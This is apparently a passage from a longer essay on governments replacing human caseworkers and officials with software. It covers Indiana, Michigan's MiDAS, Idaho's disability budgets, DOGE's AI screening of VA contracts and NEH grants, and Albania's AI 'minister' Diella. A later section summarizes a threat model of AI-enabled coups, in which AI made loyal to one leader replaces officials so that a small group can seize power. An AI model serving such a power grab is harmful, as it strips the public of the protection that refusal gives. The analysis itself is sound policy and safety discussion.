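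As soon as the system reached its first twelve counties, the call centres struggled, and staff processed applications late and did not follow proper procedures. The state nevertheless extended the system to 59 of its 92 counties. Then a recession more than doubled unemployment, floods hit the state, and officials expanded IBM's work eleven times. One addition was a new health insurance plan that attracted far more applications than the state had forecast.

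Officials continued to praise the project, which Daniels called "far better than what preceded it" in December 2008. Three months later a new head of the welfare agency sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including long waits, high staff turnover and wrongly filed documents. Claimants, lawyers, campaigners and legislators' offices were also complaining to the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. That agency told Indiana it was not complying with federal rules.

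In September 2009 Indiana adopted a hybrid system, which officials called Plan B. It returned eligibility decisions to local offices and gave claimants more in-person contact with staff, while keeping some of the new technology. The state gave IBM notice in October, and the contract ended in December.

It is hard to say how much the error rate changed. The contract included stricter accuracy measures, with financial penalties, but they would apply only once the system covered every county. That never happened, so the state expanded the system without the penalties that were supposed to keep it accurate.

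The effect on claimants is clearer. *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) used records of nearly three million people to compare counties that had switched to IBM's system with counties that had not. A year after the switch, enrolment had fallen by 15% for food assistance, 24% for cash assistance to families and 4% for Medicaid. Wu and Meyer attribute much of the difference between the programs to how hard each benefit was to renew. The people who lost benefits at renewal tended to have lower incomes, less education and more disabilities. They had probably relied most on caseworkers for help with missing documents or confusing forms.

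Restoring local decisions did not automatically bring back the people who had dropped out of Medicaid. Four years after Indiana ended the system, enrolment was still 2% lower in the counties that had used it than in the others.

### Why Indiana could switch back

When Indiana stopped the rollout, 33 counties with just over half the state's caseload had not switched to the new system. IBM was helping to process applications in those counties, but under the old procedures, so the state probably still had staff and supervisors who knew how to handle a case locally. It would have had fewer of them if it had finished the rollout.

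The state could also end the contract fairly easily, either because of serious failures by IBM or for any other reason if it decided that leaving was in its best interest. It did not have to win a lawsuit before changing the system.

The lawsuits that followed lasted most of a decade. In May 2010 Indiana sued IBM for more than $170 million, and IBM sued Indiana for more than $52 million. Law360 (2012) quoted the trial judge as saying "Neither party deserves to win this case," but he ruled mostly for IBM. Higher courts disagreed with him about whether IBM's failures were serious enough to justify ending the contract for cause. In 2017 another judge awarded the state $128 million, while the state owed IBM about $50 million for unpaid fees and equipment, according to *State of Indiana Awarded $128 Million in IBM Case* (2017), a news release from the state's lawyers, Barnes & Thornburg. The Indiana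 Supreme Court (2019) upheld $125 million in direct damages. One justice dissented in part and described the hybrid system as more expensive than the original.

Indiana also remained dependent on contractors, including companies that had worked under IBM. It had asked IBM to stay on as its technology supplier, and after ending the contract it took over some of IBM's subcontracts. An appeals court held that the state owed IBM $40 million for these, despite IBM's failures, because being able to take them over was valuable to the state (The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court*).

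Indiana might have learned from Texas, which had already tried the kind of remote system Indiana was copying. Texas cancelled its contract with the consulting firm Accenture in 2007, after a rollout in two counties wrongly ended thousands of cases. Wu and Meyer note that by 2016 every state had online applications, call centres or telephone interviews for food assistance, up from ten in 2002. Indiana's revolt restored local caseworkers there, but the wider move towards remote services continued.

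### Michigan's fraud accusations

Michigan automated a more serious judgment, whether a person claiming unemployment benefits had committed fraud. *Technology and Public Law*, the opening chapter of a book on automation in government, describes how the state laid off staff at its unemployment agency and introduced a $46 million system called MiDAS. Governor Rick Snyder, a former venture capitalist, had promised to run the state like a business. The chapter dates his decision to 2001, but he did not take office until 2011, and the false accusations it describes date from 2013 to 2015.

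MiDAS treated any discrepancy in a person's data as evidence of fraud and automatically made a finding against them. The agency could then demand a penalty of four times the money supposedly owed, plus interest. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $2,000 could have to repay it and pay an $8,000 penalty. The agency took money from people's wages and tax refunds.

The system had an error rate of 93% and falsely accused more than 40,000 people. About 1,100 filed for bankruptcy. But it collected more than $60 million in four years, so an official looking only at the budget might have thought it was working well.

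A person investigating a discrepancy can ask whether the employer entered the wrong dates or the claimant misunderstood a question. Neither mistake is fraud, which requires intent to deceive. After laying off staff, the agency had fewer people to ask such questions, just as the software was generating many more cases that required them.

In a 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to stop using MiDAS's automated functions without human review, to reverse certain fraud findings, and to refund the money collected from them. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in July 2022 that people seeking damages could sue state agencies for violating their constitutional rights, and the state settled their class action for $20 million in January 2023.

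The settlement formally restored human review, but this does not necessarily mean the agency has recovered the ability to make decisions itself. The effect of review depends on who does it. An experienced investigator might telephone the employer and the claimant, while a new employee with hundreds of cases waiting might approve whatever the software has proposed. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, human review of every selected case did not protect parents.

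### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho's Medicaid program helps adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. About 3,600 people were in the program when its budgeting system came before a federal court. Each year an assessor visited each person, completed a form of about six pages and entered the answers into a computer, which calculated the most that Medicaid would spend on that person's care.

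The software started with a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the example of a woman identified as K.C., whose budget started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of where she lived, for a total of $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

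When Idaho cut people's budgets in 2011, its notices did not explain why, and the state claimed that the formula was a trade secret. A group of participants, represented by the Idaho branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), sued in January 2012 in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), the participants could not attack the formula directly because the state kept it secret, so they argued that the state had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. The court ordered the state to restore the old budgets while the case continued.

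The participants' lawyers eventually learned how the state had built the formula. It started with records of 3,512 people and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many others had identification numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems, or missing or absurd information, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original total. The court's figure of 66% unused appears to leave out the first 1,300.

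The department's own analyst had found that one region was substantially underrepresented in the sample of 733 records. The department argued that the sample was large enough for a statistically sound result, but a large enough sample can still be unrepresentative. The department estimated that the formula gave too little to as many as 15% of participants, or about 540 people. It had never checked the actual number, and it had not updated the formula each year, although it knew it should.

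Participants had once been able to ask a member of staff to reconsider the computer's figure, and 62% of the budgets reviewed this way went up. People with inadequate budgets were more likely to ask, so this was not the formula's overall error rate. But it shows that the department had a working human check, which it then abolished. Participants could still appeal, but the first stage was an informal review by one of two managers, who could raise a budget only if the person's health and safety required it.

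### Nine years without a replacement

In March 2016 the court ruled that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated participants' right to due process. The state agreed in a settlement to build a new budgeting system, ideally within two years, and the court approved the settlement in January 2017.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) explains why this did not happen. The department chose a commercial assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale after consulting a working group that included the participants' lawyers. The department still had no new system by late 2020, and the court set a deadline of June 2022.

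In 2021 the participants' lawyers asked to see the assessment's user manual. The department was willing to share it, but the publisher refused. A judge ruled in 2023 that keeping the manual from participants throughout the process "defies logic", as the ACLU of Idaho reported. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, and the department had to start again with another assessment.

The department had also caused some of the delay. Idaho had accepted extra federal money during the pandemic on the condition that it did not reduce certain services. The department said that federal officials therefore wanted it to run the old and new assessments side by side. It decided to wait until the condition expired in March 2024 instead of looking for money to run both or asking the court for more time. In March 2025 the court held the department in contempt, but acknowledged that it had made serious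 efforts and called the question close.

In the meantime, each participant keeps the highest budget they have received since July 2011 and can ask for more if their health or safety requires it, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. This protection resembles the English decision to let students keep the higher of two grades. It works less well over many years, because people's needs change and the cost of care rises. People who joined the program later may also have no generous old budget to keep.

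The participants' lawyers proposed relying on human judgment instead. Department staff already reviewed a care plan for each person, so the cost of the approved plan could become the budget, and only people who asked for a calculated figure would need one. The department objected that the change would need approval from the legislature and federal officials, could raise costs and create waiting lists, and would take as many hours as introducing a new assessment. The court rejected the proposal because it thought the change would delay a permanent solution.

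Idaho therefore had people who could assess a care plan, but it was less willing to let their assessments determine how much it spent. A formula limits spending before anyone plans a person's care, while staff who start with the person's needs may find that meeting them costs more than the state wants to pay, so even an agency with competent staff can prefer the software.

In January 2026 the department was "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). The legislature had raised payments to care providers in 2022, partly to support the new system. The overview suggested that legislators could take back that part of the money because the system never arrived. A 2026 bill proposed cutting the payments by $21.8 million, News From The States reported. The participants had won in court, but the delay gave legislators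 a reason to withdraw money meant to carry out the settlement.

### What an agency has to recover

Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes over AI and other automated systems and found that institutions could change course fairly quickly when they had a workable alternative. Stanford's hospital system, for example, took only days to drop an algorithm for allocating COVID-19 vaccines and let people decide instead. But a dispute can end without restoring what the software replaced. Pi and colleagues count an American eating-disorder charity's case as resolved within a year because the charity shut down a chatbot that gave harmful advice, though this did not in itself bring back the human helpline the chatbot had replaced. In Arkansas, a court struck down an algorithm that had cut disabled people's home care, and the state replaced it with another automated tool in 2019.

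A government can get out of a contract quickly if it has planned for this. Indiana had to give two months' notice. Idaho wanted to keep its supplier, but the supplier left. A government therefore needs the right to end a contract, and the right to keep using and explaining the system if the supplier ends it.

Legal access to the software took much longer in Idaho. The participants sued in 2012 but did not win a general right to inspect and copy the data behind their budgets until June 2016. *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (Winmill, 2016) still left open whether they could see the materials for the commercial assessment then in use. The dispute over the next assessment's manual lasted until 2024, when the court refused to reconsider its ruling. Without access, claimants cannot tell what went wrong, and an agency may not be able to explain its decisions to them.

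Good records also take time to rebuild, because an agency cannot recover an assessment that nobody wrote down. Idaho assesses its participants once a year, so collecting a full set of new records would take at least a year. The state would need several years to find out how well budgets based on those records met people's needs.

An agency can hire caseworkers faster than they can gain experience. It can teach the written rules in a course, but good caseworkers learn much of what they know through practice and seldom write it down. They might know which employers issue confusing payslips, or when an unanswered letter probably means that somebody is in hospital. New employees usually learn this from longer-serving colleagues, which is difficult if the agency has dismissed them all. Mass dismissals, such as those in US federal agencies under the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), can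 therefore do damage that later hiring takes years to repair.

Experienced staff also notice when software is wrong, as Colleen Taylor did with Robodebt. An agency that loses such people is less likely to discover that a system is bad and less able to replace it.

Staff who keep their jobs may lose skill too. Someone who only approved a computer's proposals, like the Dutch grants officers of the early 1980s, would probably struggle after ten years to decide a difficult case alone. The American cases do not show how quickly this happens, since Wu and Meyer measured enrolment and the courts did not test how well caseworkers made decisions. A better test would be to have staff decide similar files without software before and after a year or two of relying on it.

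Evidence from other professions would be useful but might not transfer well to casework. A doctor who misses something on a scan may learn of the mistake from a later test, but a caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim may never hear from the person again, so a decline in judgment could go unnoticed for longer. Caseworkers, however, can look up a forgotten rule and usually have more time to think than a doctor in the middle of a procedure.

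### Whether AI makes rebuilding easier

AI could make much of this work cheaper. It can write software quickly, so an agency may no longer need years and a large budget to replace a supplier's program. AI can also search old files for similar cases, translate rules into plain language and create practice cases for new staff. With such help, Indiana might have found it easier to run its own system instead of taking over IBM's subcontracts.

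AI would have helped Idaho less. The state's formula only added and subtracted amounts in a spreadsheet, and writing a new one was less difficult than choosing an assessment, arguing about a manual and dealing with federal conditions, which took years. AI might have spotted the faulty records sooner, but it could not have supplied the missing answers or decided how much Idaho ought to spend on disabled people, which was much of what the two sides disagreed about.

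Using AI to train staff could make an agency more independent if the staff eventually learn to work without it. If new caseworkers instead ask a commercial model what to do with each claim, the agency has only replaced one supplier with another. Like Idaho, it would risk a company withdrawing its product or refusing to disclose how it works. The agency could reduce this risk by running a model on its own computers. But staff might still be unable to get a reliable explanation of why the model recommended a particular budget, whereas anyone with Idaho's spreadsheet could check K.C.'s budget line by line.

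An agency could find out how much it depends on its software by having staff decide a small, random share of claims each month without it. This would cost money and slow some decisions, but it would keep staff in practice and produce human decisions to compare with the software's. It would also show whether the agency could cope if a court or an angry public forced it to turn the software off.

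## DOGE and the use of AI in place of distrusted officials

In Indiana and Idaho, people harmed by automated systems asked for more human judgment, but anger at government can also lead to less of it. Donald Trump won the 2024 US presidential election after promising to dismantle the "deep state", his term for officials he said were working against elected leaders. On his first day back in office he created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit that the businessman Elon Musk ran at first. Within weeks its staff were using AI for work that career officials normally did. Trump's supporters had voted against these officials, but nobody had asked them whether software should do the officials' work.

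Distrust of officials led to automation partly through short deadlines. In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants, far too little time for people to read them all. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, the federal judge Colleen McMahon (2026) quotes testimony from Nate Cavanaugh, who led DOGE's team for small agencies, that the team worked quickly to keep government employees from "dragging their feet on cancellations".

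The administration was also cutting the workforce. About 75,000 civilian federal employees, roughly 3% of the total, signed up for a voluntary resignation program, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s DOGE to Lead White House Purge of Federal Regulations*. The Department of Veterans Affairs alone aimed to cut around 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 staff.

### Cancelling veterans' contracts

The VA, which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, had about 76,000 contracts to review. DOGE gave the job to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government. He started on 17 March 2025 and finished a first version of his program the next day, using AI to help write the code. In June the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of the program and its results.

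The program sent an AI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which usually covered only the opening pages. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the VA had already signed a contract for it. The model extracted details such as the contract's number and value, then decided whether the contract was "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel it. Lavingia instructed it to spare anything that directly supported patient care and to flag diversity programs, some "soft services", and work that VA employees could do themselves. His instructions left out what a hospital needs to run and which contracts the law required.

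The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were in a public database. It flagged internet service for VA offices because this was several steps removed from patient care. It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, because it found none of the details it was supposed to extract and treated the work as administrative. It flagged more than 500 other contracts on the grounds that the VA could easily take over the work, although Lavingia acknowledged that a hiring freeze prevented the VA from recruiting people to do it.

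A newer model that read whole contracts would have avoided some of these mistakes. It would still have had to guess what counted as direct support for patients, and DOGE was pushing those guesses toward flagging more contracts. ProPublica found that whenever the instructions corrected past errors, the error had been to flag too few contracts. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that the program wasn't aggressive enough.

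The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia gave the list to VA employees. He said that they corrected the wrong values and that nobody cancelled a contract without human review. The VA said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. But employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Even before Lavingia arrived, some of them had been given only a few hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited them to 255 characters.

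ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts that the program had flagged and the VA cancelled, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The program may not have caused those cancellations, because the VA cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all and might have chosen the same ones without it. Democrats in Congress asked for details that could have settled the question, but the VA did not provide them.

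### Screening humanities grants

Much more is known about DOGE's work at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), because scholars and writers sued and the court made the government disclose its records. The NEH funds historical research, archives, museums and similar projects. Outside experts and staff assess each application, a council of private citizens makes a recommendation, and the chairperson decides. One official who had worked there for about twenty years could remember only a couple of cancelled grants, both to recipients who had broken the terms.

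After Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), NEH staff rated the grants awarded under Joe Biden by how closely they related to DEI. Cavanaugh and his colleague Justin Fox then took over. Both were in their twenties and had never worked in government, grant administration or the humanities. Fox searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "immigrants" and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

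Fox also wanted reasons to cancel grants that the staff had rated as unrelated to DEI. He pasted short project descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and give a reason, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications.

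Almost anything about culture can relate "at all" to diversity. ChatGPT's answer was yes for a history of how plastics companies influenced building codes, a museum of ornamental metalwork, and the preservation of old Boston Pops radio broadcasts. Fortune (2026) reports that one museum lost $350,000 for a new heating and air-conditioning system. Other answers followed a clearer pattern. ChatGPT's answer was yes for discussions about Chinese American veterans but no for a similar project for veterans in West Texas.

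The law gave the decision to the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. On 1 April 2025 he asked Fox to spare any grant whose entry in the spreadsheet showed no connection to DEI. Fox and Cavanaugh refused, so ChatGPT's answers could be used to cancel grants but not to spare them. DOGE wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from outside the agency's email system. Cancelling more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, took three weeks from the first meeting.

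DOGE would probably have cancelled most of these grants even without AI. Its lists contained about 1,477 grants, of which 1,057 had been labelled as DEI. It spared only about 40 Biden-era grants, and McDonald testified that the aim was "a clean slate". ChatGPT mainly supplied written reasons for decisions DOGE was already inclined to make.

Those reasons later helped the people who sued. PBS News' *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional* (2026) reported that on 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled the cancellations unconstitutional and found that DOGE had no authority to make them. In hundreds of cases ChatGPT had given a project's focus on a particular race, sex or other protected characteristic as the reason for its answer, whereas an official acting for the same reason might have been careful not to write it down.

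The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon rejected this and called ChatGPT "the Government’s chosen instrument", in a passage the Free Speech Center quotes. If other courts agree, agencies will be as responsible for the reasons a chatbot generates as for those an official gives.

The government first gave the plaintiffs 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT, and handed over about 3,700 more only after the court ordered it to complete the record. In a separate freedom-of-information case, the government told the Supreme Court that DOGE only gave advice.

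The ruling came too late for some recipients. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 grant to write a book about a temple theft and said that the NEH had required her to take a year's leave. Her grant was due to end on 30 April 2026, a week before the judgment. McMahon told the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not order it to pay anyone immediately. She had also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims about program closures and staff cuts at the NEH, so the agency could be told to restore its grants without getting back the staff who ran them. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), one of the plaintiffs, appealed over the closed offices and programs.

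### Repealing and writing regulations

Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations* describes a July 2025 presentation, first reported by The Washington Post, about DOGE's AI tool for reviewing some 200,000 federal rules. DOGE thought the government could eliminate about half of them because the law no longer required them.

DOGE tested AI early on at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), where it said its tool had assessed 1,083 sections of the department's regulations in under two weeks. FedScoop obtained slides shown to HUD staff about a tool called SweetREX, which would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule. Lawyers would review the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision. The reviewers had reason to check carefully, because TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law, still tasked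 with deleting half of US regulations* reported errors in how DOGE's tool interpreted the law.

The target of 100,000 rules was an ambition, and a White House spokesman said at the time that "no single plan has been approved or green-lit", according to The Western Journal, a conservative news site. An agency that wants to repeal a regulation normally has to publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons that a court would accept. AI can speed up the paperwork, but it doesn't remove these legal requirements.

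Even a tool that interpreted the law perfectly could not have settled which rules to repeal. Congress often authorizes an agency to regulate something but lets it decide whether a rule is worth having. A safety rule may save lives even if the law does not require it. DOGE treated every rule the law did not require as a candidate for deletion, which was a political choice made on behalf of the whole government but presented as a legal test.

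The Department of Transportation also planned to use AI to write rules. In December 2025 it showed more than 100 employees how Google's Gemini could draft them, and ProPublica reported on the plan the next month. The presenter asked the audience for a topic and typed in keywords. Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed regulation, although one employee recalled that the actual text of the rule seemed to be missing. The presenter reportedly said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and that staff would correct its mistakes.

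The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals, and some employees feared that errors could kill people. The department had already used AI to draft a still unpublished aviation rule. But two senior technology officials in the administration doubted its claim to be leading a wider change, and one called it "very much a marketing thing".

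Since Trump's return, the department had lost a net of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. That leaves fewer people to write rules or catch mistakes in drafts. An agency that starts using AI because it distrusts its experts may soon depend on it to replace the experts who have left.

According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, and agencies are developing AI that sorts public comments on proposed rules. Sorting could help officials find the important comments. But if AI also writes the proposal, an official could approve a regulation after reading little of the rule or the objections to it.

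### Control by elected leaders

Supporters of this approach reasonably complain that voters can remove a president but not a career official, and that an election means less if officials can obstruct the winner until the next one. Software might carry out the winner's policies without obstruction. The U.S. government likewise argued in court that it was running its programs according to the goals of an elected branch. Albania's government has made a related case for AI as a remedy for corrupt officials.

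Speed also matters to the public. In 2025 the VA was receiving more than two million disability claims a year and took an average of 130 days to decide one. About 3% of recent claims had gone through a pilot that decided them in less than 30 days. A senior official hoped to raise this share to 30% and beyond, which veterans waiting for money have good reason to want.

Software could make government more open. Lavingia published a version of his program so that anyone could see how the VA was choosing contracts to cut. The public can rarely examine an official's reasoning so closely. But this openness depended on Lavingia, and DOGE dismissed him after he gave a magazine interview about his work.

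The NEH case offers little evidence that officials were sabotaging the president. Its staff had rated the grants as instructed. McDonald shared the aim of starting afresh and objected only when DOGE's stated reason did not fit the grant. Cavanaugh complained that the process had been "dragging out for two or three weeks", a short time to reconsider grants that experts had taken months to assess.

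These tools also did not reliably carry out policy as directed. The VA had promised to protect patient care, yet the model flagged the maintenance of patient lifts. An order to cut waste or end DEI leaves most of the difficult questions open. A good official would ask what the minister meant, but the models generated their own answers for each contract and grant.

A tool that followed the president's wishes exactly could still have been undemocratic. Congress is elected too, and it had told the NEH to support work reflecting the country's diversity, including the cultures of minority and tribal communities. DOGE treated some of these subjects as grounds for cancellation. An official who refuses an order may be obstructing what voters chose, but may also be defending a law that their elected representatives passed.

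Critics argue that AI transfers decisions to whoever writes its instructions. Bovens and Zouridis found a similar shift when Dutch agencies automated their work, but DOGE's instructions were far cruder than legal rules. Lavingia wrote his instructions on his second day, and Fox's consisted of a couple of sentences. Neither was elected, and McDonald, who was legally responsible, could not explain afterwards why DOGE had kept some grants and cancelled similar ones. The NEH's chief information officer told one recipient that staff like him "didn’t realize it was happening".

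Keeping officials in place would not have been enough to prevent this, because many people don't refuse unlawful orders even when they can. McDonald objected to some cancellations but then let DOGE use his name on the letters. In Australia, officials spent years protecting Robodebt from legal scrutiny.

### Leaders who no longer need officials

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that even the possibility of refusal protects the public. Leaders depend on other people to carry out their orders, and may not give an order they expect those people to refuse.

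AI that could do those people's jobs would remove that protection, especially if its designers made it loyal to one leader instead of to the law. The leader could replace reluctant officials and soldiers with systems that always obeyed, and would need only a few people to control them. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar loss of dependence on the public, but one that happens gradually and without anyone having to intend it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar focus on a small group deliberately using AI to seize power. A leader could begin by replacing officials in the name of efficiency, which would be popular with voters who already distrusted those officials.

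DOGE's tools fell far short of this. They sorted documents and drafted text. The VA still needed employees to correct the list of contracts, and the Transportation Department expected its staff to finish Gemini's drafts. The people who ran the tools could also account for their work. Lavingia explained his mistakes to journalists, and Fox and Cavanaugh had to testify under oath.

The humanities grants come closest to what the three authors describe. Two men overrode McDonald, the agency's head, and bypassed its staff and expert council. But their power came mainly from the White House and from his willingness to go along. They could have sent the same letters to every recipient of a Biden-era grant without using a chatbot.

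Cancelling grants is also much easier than awarding them. DOGE could stop the payments without knowing anything about ancient manuscripts or metalwork, but the NEH can't spend the money well without people who can judge such projects. A leader who only wants to shut programs down can already manage without most officials, but one who wants to run a country without them would need AI that could do their jobs competently for years.

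The mistakes of 2025 are weak evidence that replacing officials with AI will remain impossible. Lavingia's model was outdated even when he used it, and AI has improved a great deal since. More capable systems would misread fewer contracts and need fewer people to correct their mistakes. They would also make it easier for a leader to do without officials who might refuse orders.

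## Albania's AI minister and public support for machine government

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and take corruption out of public procurement, the government's buying of goods and services from companies. Rama presented Diella itself as the reform, whereas DOGE's staff had used AI with little publicity to do the work of distrusted officials.

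Diella, whose name means "sun", began as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal. The National Agency for Information Society built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta*. In *AI in public Procurement*, Brojka (2026) puts the share of public services available digitally at 95%. Officials said Diella had helped issue about 36,600 documents and provide nearly 1,000 services since January 2025, according to Particle.news' *Albania Appoints AI ‘Minister’ Diella to Run Public Tenders*. Helping people obtain documents takes much less judgment than deciding which companies should win public contracts.

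### What Rama promised

Accounts differed on how much power Diella would have over public contracts. MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) said Diella would manage and award all of them, making the process "100% free of corruption". Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) and EUISS (2025), the European Union's security research institute, described the job as overseeing them. Whoever awards a contract decides who gets the money, whereas an overseer can warn an official about a suspicious tender.

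Before the appointment, Rama said that AI would power 95% of the procurement process by 2026 and that the system would be fully operational by the end of that year, Tirfax News reported. The system would remove human contact from nearly every stage.

The president's decree made Rama, the prime minister, responsible for creating and running Diella, so legal responsibility stayed with a human. Gazmend Bardhi, an opposition politician, called the appointment potentially unconstitutional, and legal experts said that Diella's status needed clarification. When the new government came before parliament a week later, it played a speech by Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress. *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) quotes the avatar telling members that the constitution "doesn’t speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Opposition members protested in the chamber.

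The speech did not answer the practical part of the objection. Parliament can question a human minister, and a court can send one to prison. A company that loses a contract unfairly also needs to know whose decision it is challenging.

Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that the actor Anila Bisha sued the government for using her face and voice for Diella's avatar without her consent. If she wins, the government may have to change how Diella looks and sounds, but this would not affect how Diella awards contracts.

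### What had changed by late 2026

Fourteen months after the announcement, the government had not yet built the system. On 17 November 2026, Rama presented a reform that encourages ministries to buy through a central purchasing body, with advice from the United Nations agency UNOPS. In his speech, published in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, he said the government was ready to start work on a new electronic procurement system.

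AI would analyse risks, draft tender documents and help carry out the procedure. Diella would create a virtual file for each company from more than 40 public registers, so companies would no longer have to collect paperwork from different offices. Rama also wanted Diella to supervise technical specifications, spending limits and the evaluation of bids. But in its introduction to the speech, the government promised that humans would still make the decisions, which contradicts the original plan for Diella to award the contracts.

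The timetable had probably slipped by about a year. In the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), from October, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, promises to introduce AI into procurement that autumn. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, she aims to do so by the autumn of the following year. Rama's speech fits the later date better, since a government only ready to start building the system in November was unlikely to be using it within weeks.

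Diella's public role grew faster than its powers. The government used a video message from the avatar to introduce the November reform, according to JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026). Kokonozi (2026) reported in *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* that a second procurement assistant, "Gjoni", would soon join it. The government also planned 83 AI assistants for members of parliament. They were meant to transcribe sessions, brief members on what they had missed and suggest responses during debates, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member*. Rama's Socialists won 83 of the 140 seats in 2025. If only they receive assistants, the government will give its own side an advantage over the people who are supposed to scrutinize it.

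### The investigation of Diella's developer

By September 2026 the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays reporting by a network of investigative journalists, adds an allegation that the agency cooperated with a criminal group. In January 2026, Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* had called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement.

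An investigation does not establish guilt, and these reports contain no evidence that anyone used Diella to rig a tender. But the case exposes a weakness in the promise to remove people from procurement. Officials can fix a contract before any company bids, for example by requiring a feature that only one supplier offers. Even an impartial evaluator, human or machine, would then award the contract to that supplier. The government would also have to trust the people who maintain the software and enter the data.

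Rama's own figures suggest that Albania could improve procurement without an AI minister. He said that contracts negotiated without competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the past year, and that 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These figures measure competition, not honesty, since companies can rig a tender by agreeing in advance who will win. If the figures are accurate, though, ordinary rules and officials had made procurement much more competitive before the new system existed.

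Rama had led the government since 2013, twelve years in which the officials he now offered to replace had worked under him. An insurgent politician would have blamed him for their corruption. By promising a machine, he could offer voters a way to get rid of corrupt officials while keeping the government. He was also addressing the EU, which Albania wants to join, and said that once the system was working, no Mediterranean member could accuse Albania of lacking integrity. For these reasons, and because he announced the appointment four months after Albanians had voted, it is weak evidence that they were demanding to be governed by AI.

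### The argument for AI technocracy

It might still be right to give power to a better AI than Diella. Governments exist largely to solve problems, so it seems reasonable to judge them by results. Politicians and officials often make bad decisions because they are ignorant, biased or self-interested. If AI reliably made better ones, keeping people in charge would leave the public poorer and less healthy, and would sometimes lead to deaths.

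A thought experiment about a "magical decision box" sets aside doubts about whether AI is good enough. The box always gives the best answer to any question of public policy and never favours its makers. Anyone who would still refuse to be governed by it must value something besides good results. People who would accept it have no objection in principle to AI technocracy, so any doubts they have are about real machines and should weaken as AI improves.

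One difficulty is that the box needs a standard for what counts as best. AI pursues goals that somebody has already set, and politics is partly an argument about what those goals should be. Boston's officials, for example, could not have calculated which weights to choose for their school timetable. Letting voters choose the goals and leaving the box to find the means might not solve this, because people often discover what they care about only when they see a specific proposal, as Boston's parents did.

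People may also value the say that democracy gives them, even when they choose badly. If the box were always right, anyone who opposed it would be mistaken, and there would be no reason to let them overrule it. Defenders can reply that democracies already leave many decisions to judges and central bankers whom voters cannot dismiss. But legislatures can change the laws that judges apply and the mandates that central banks follow, and nobody would have that power over a box with the final say on everything.

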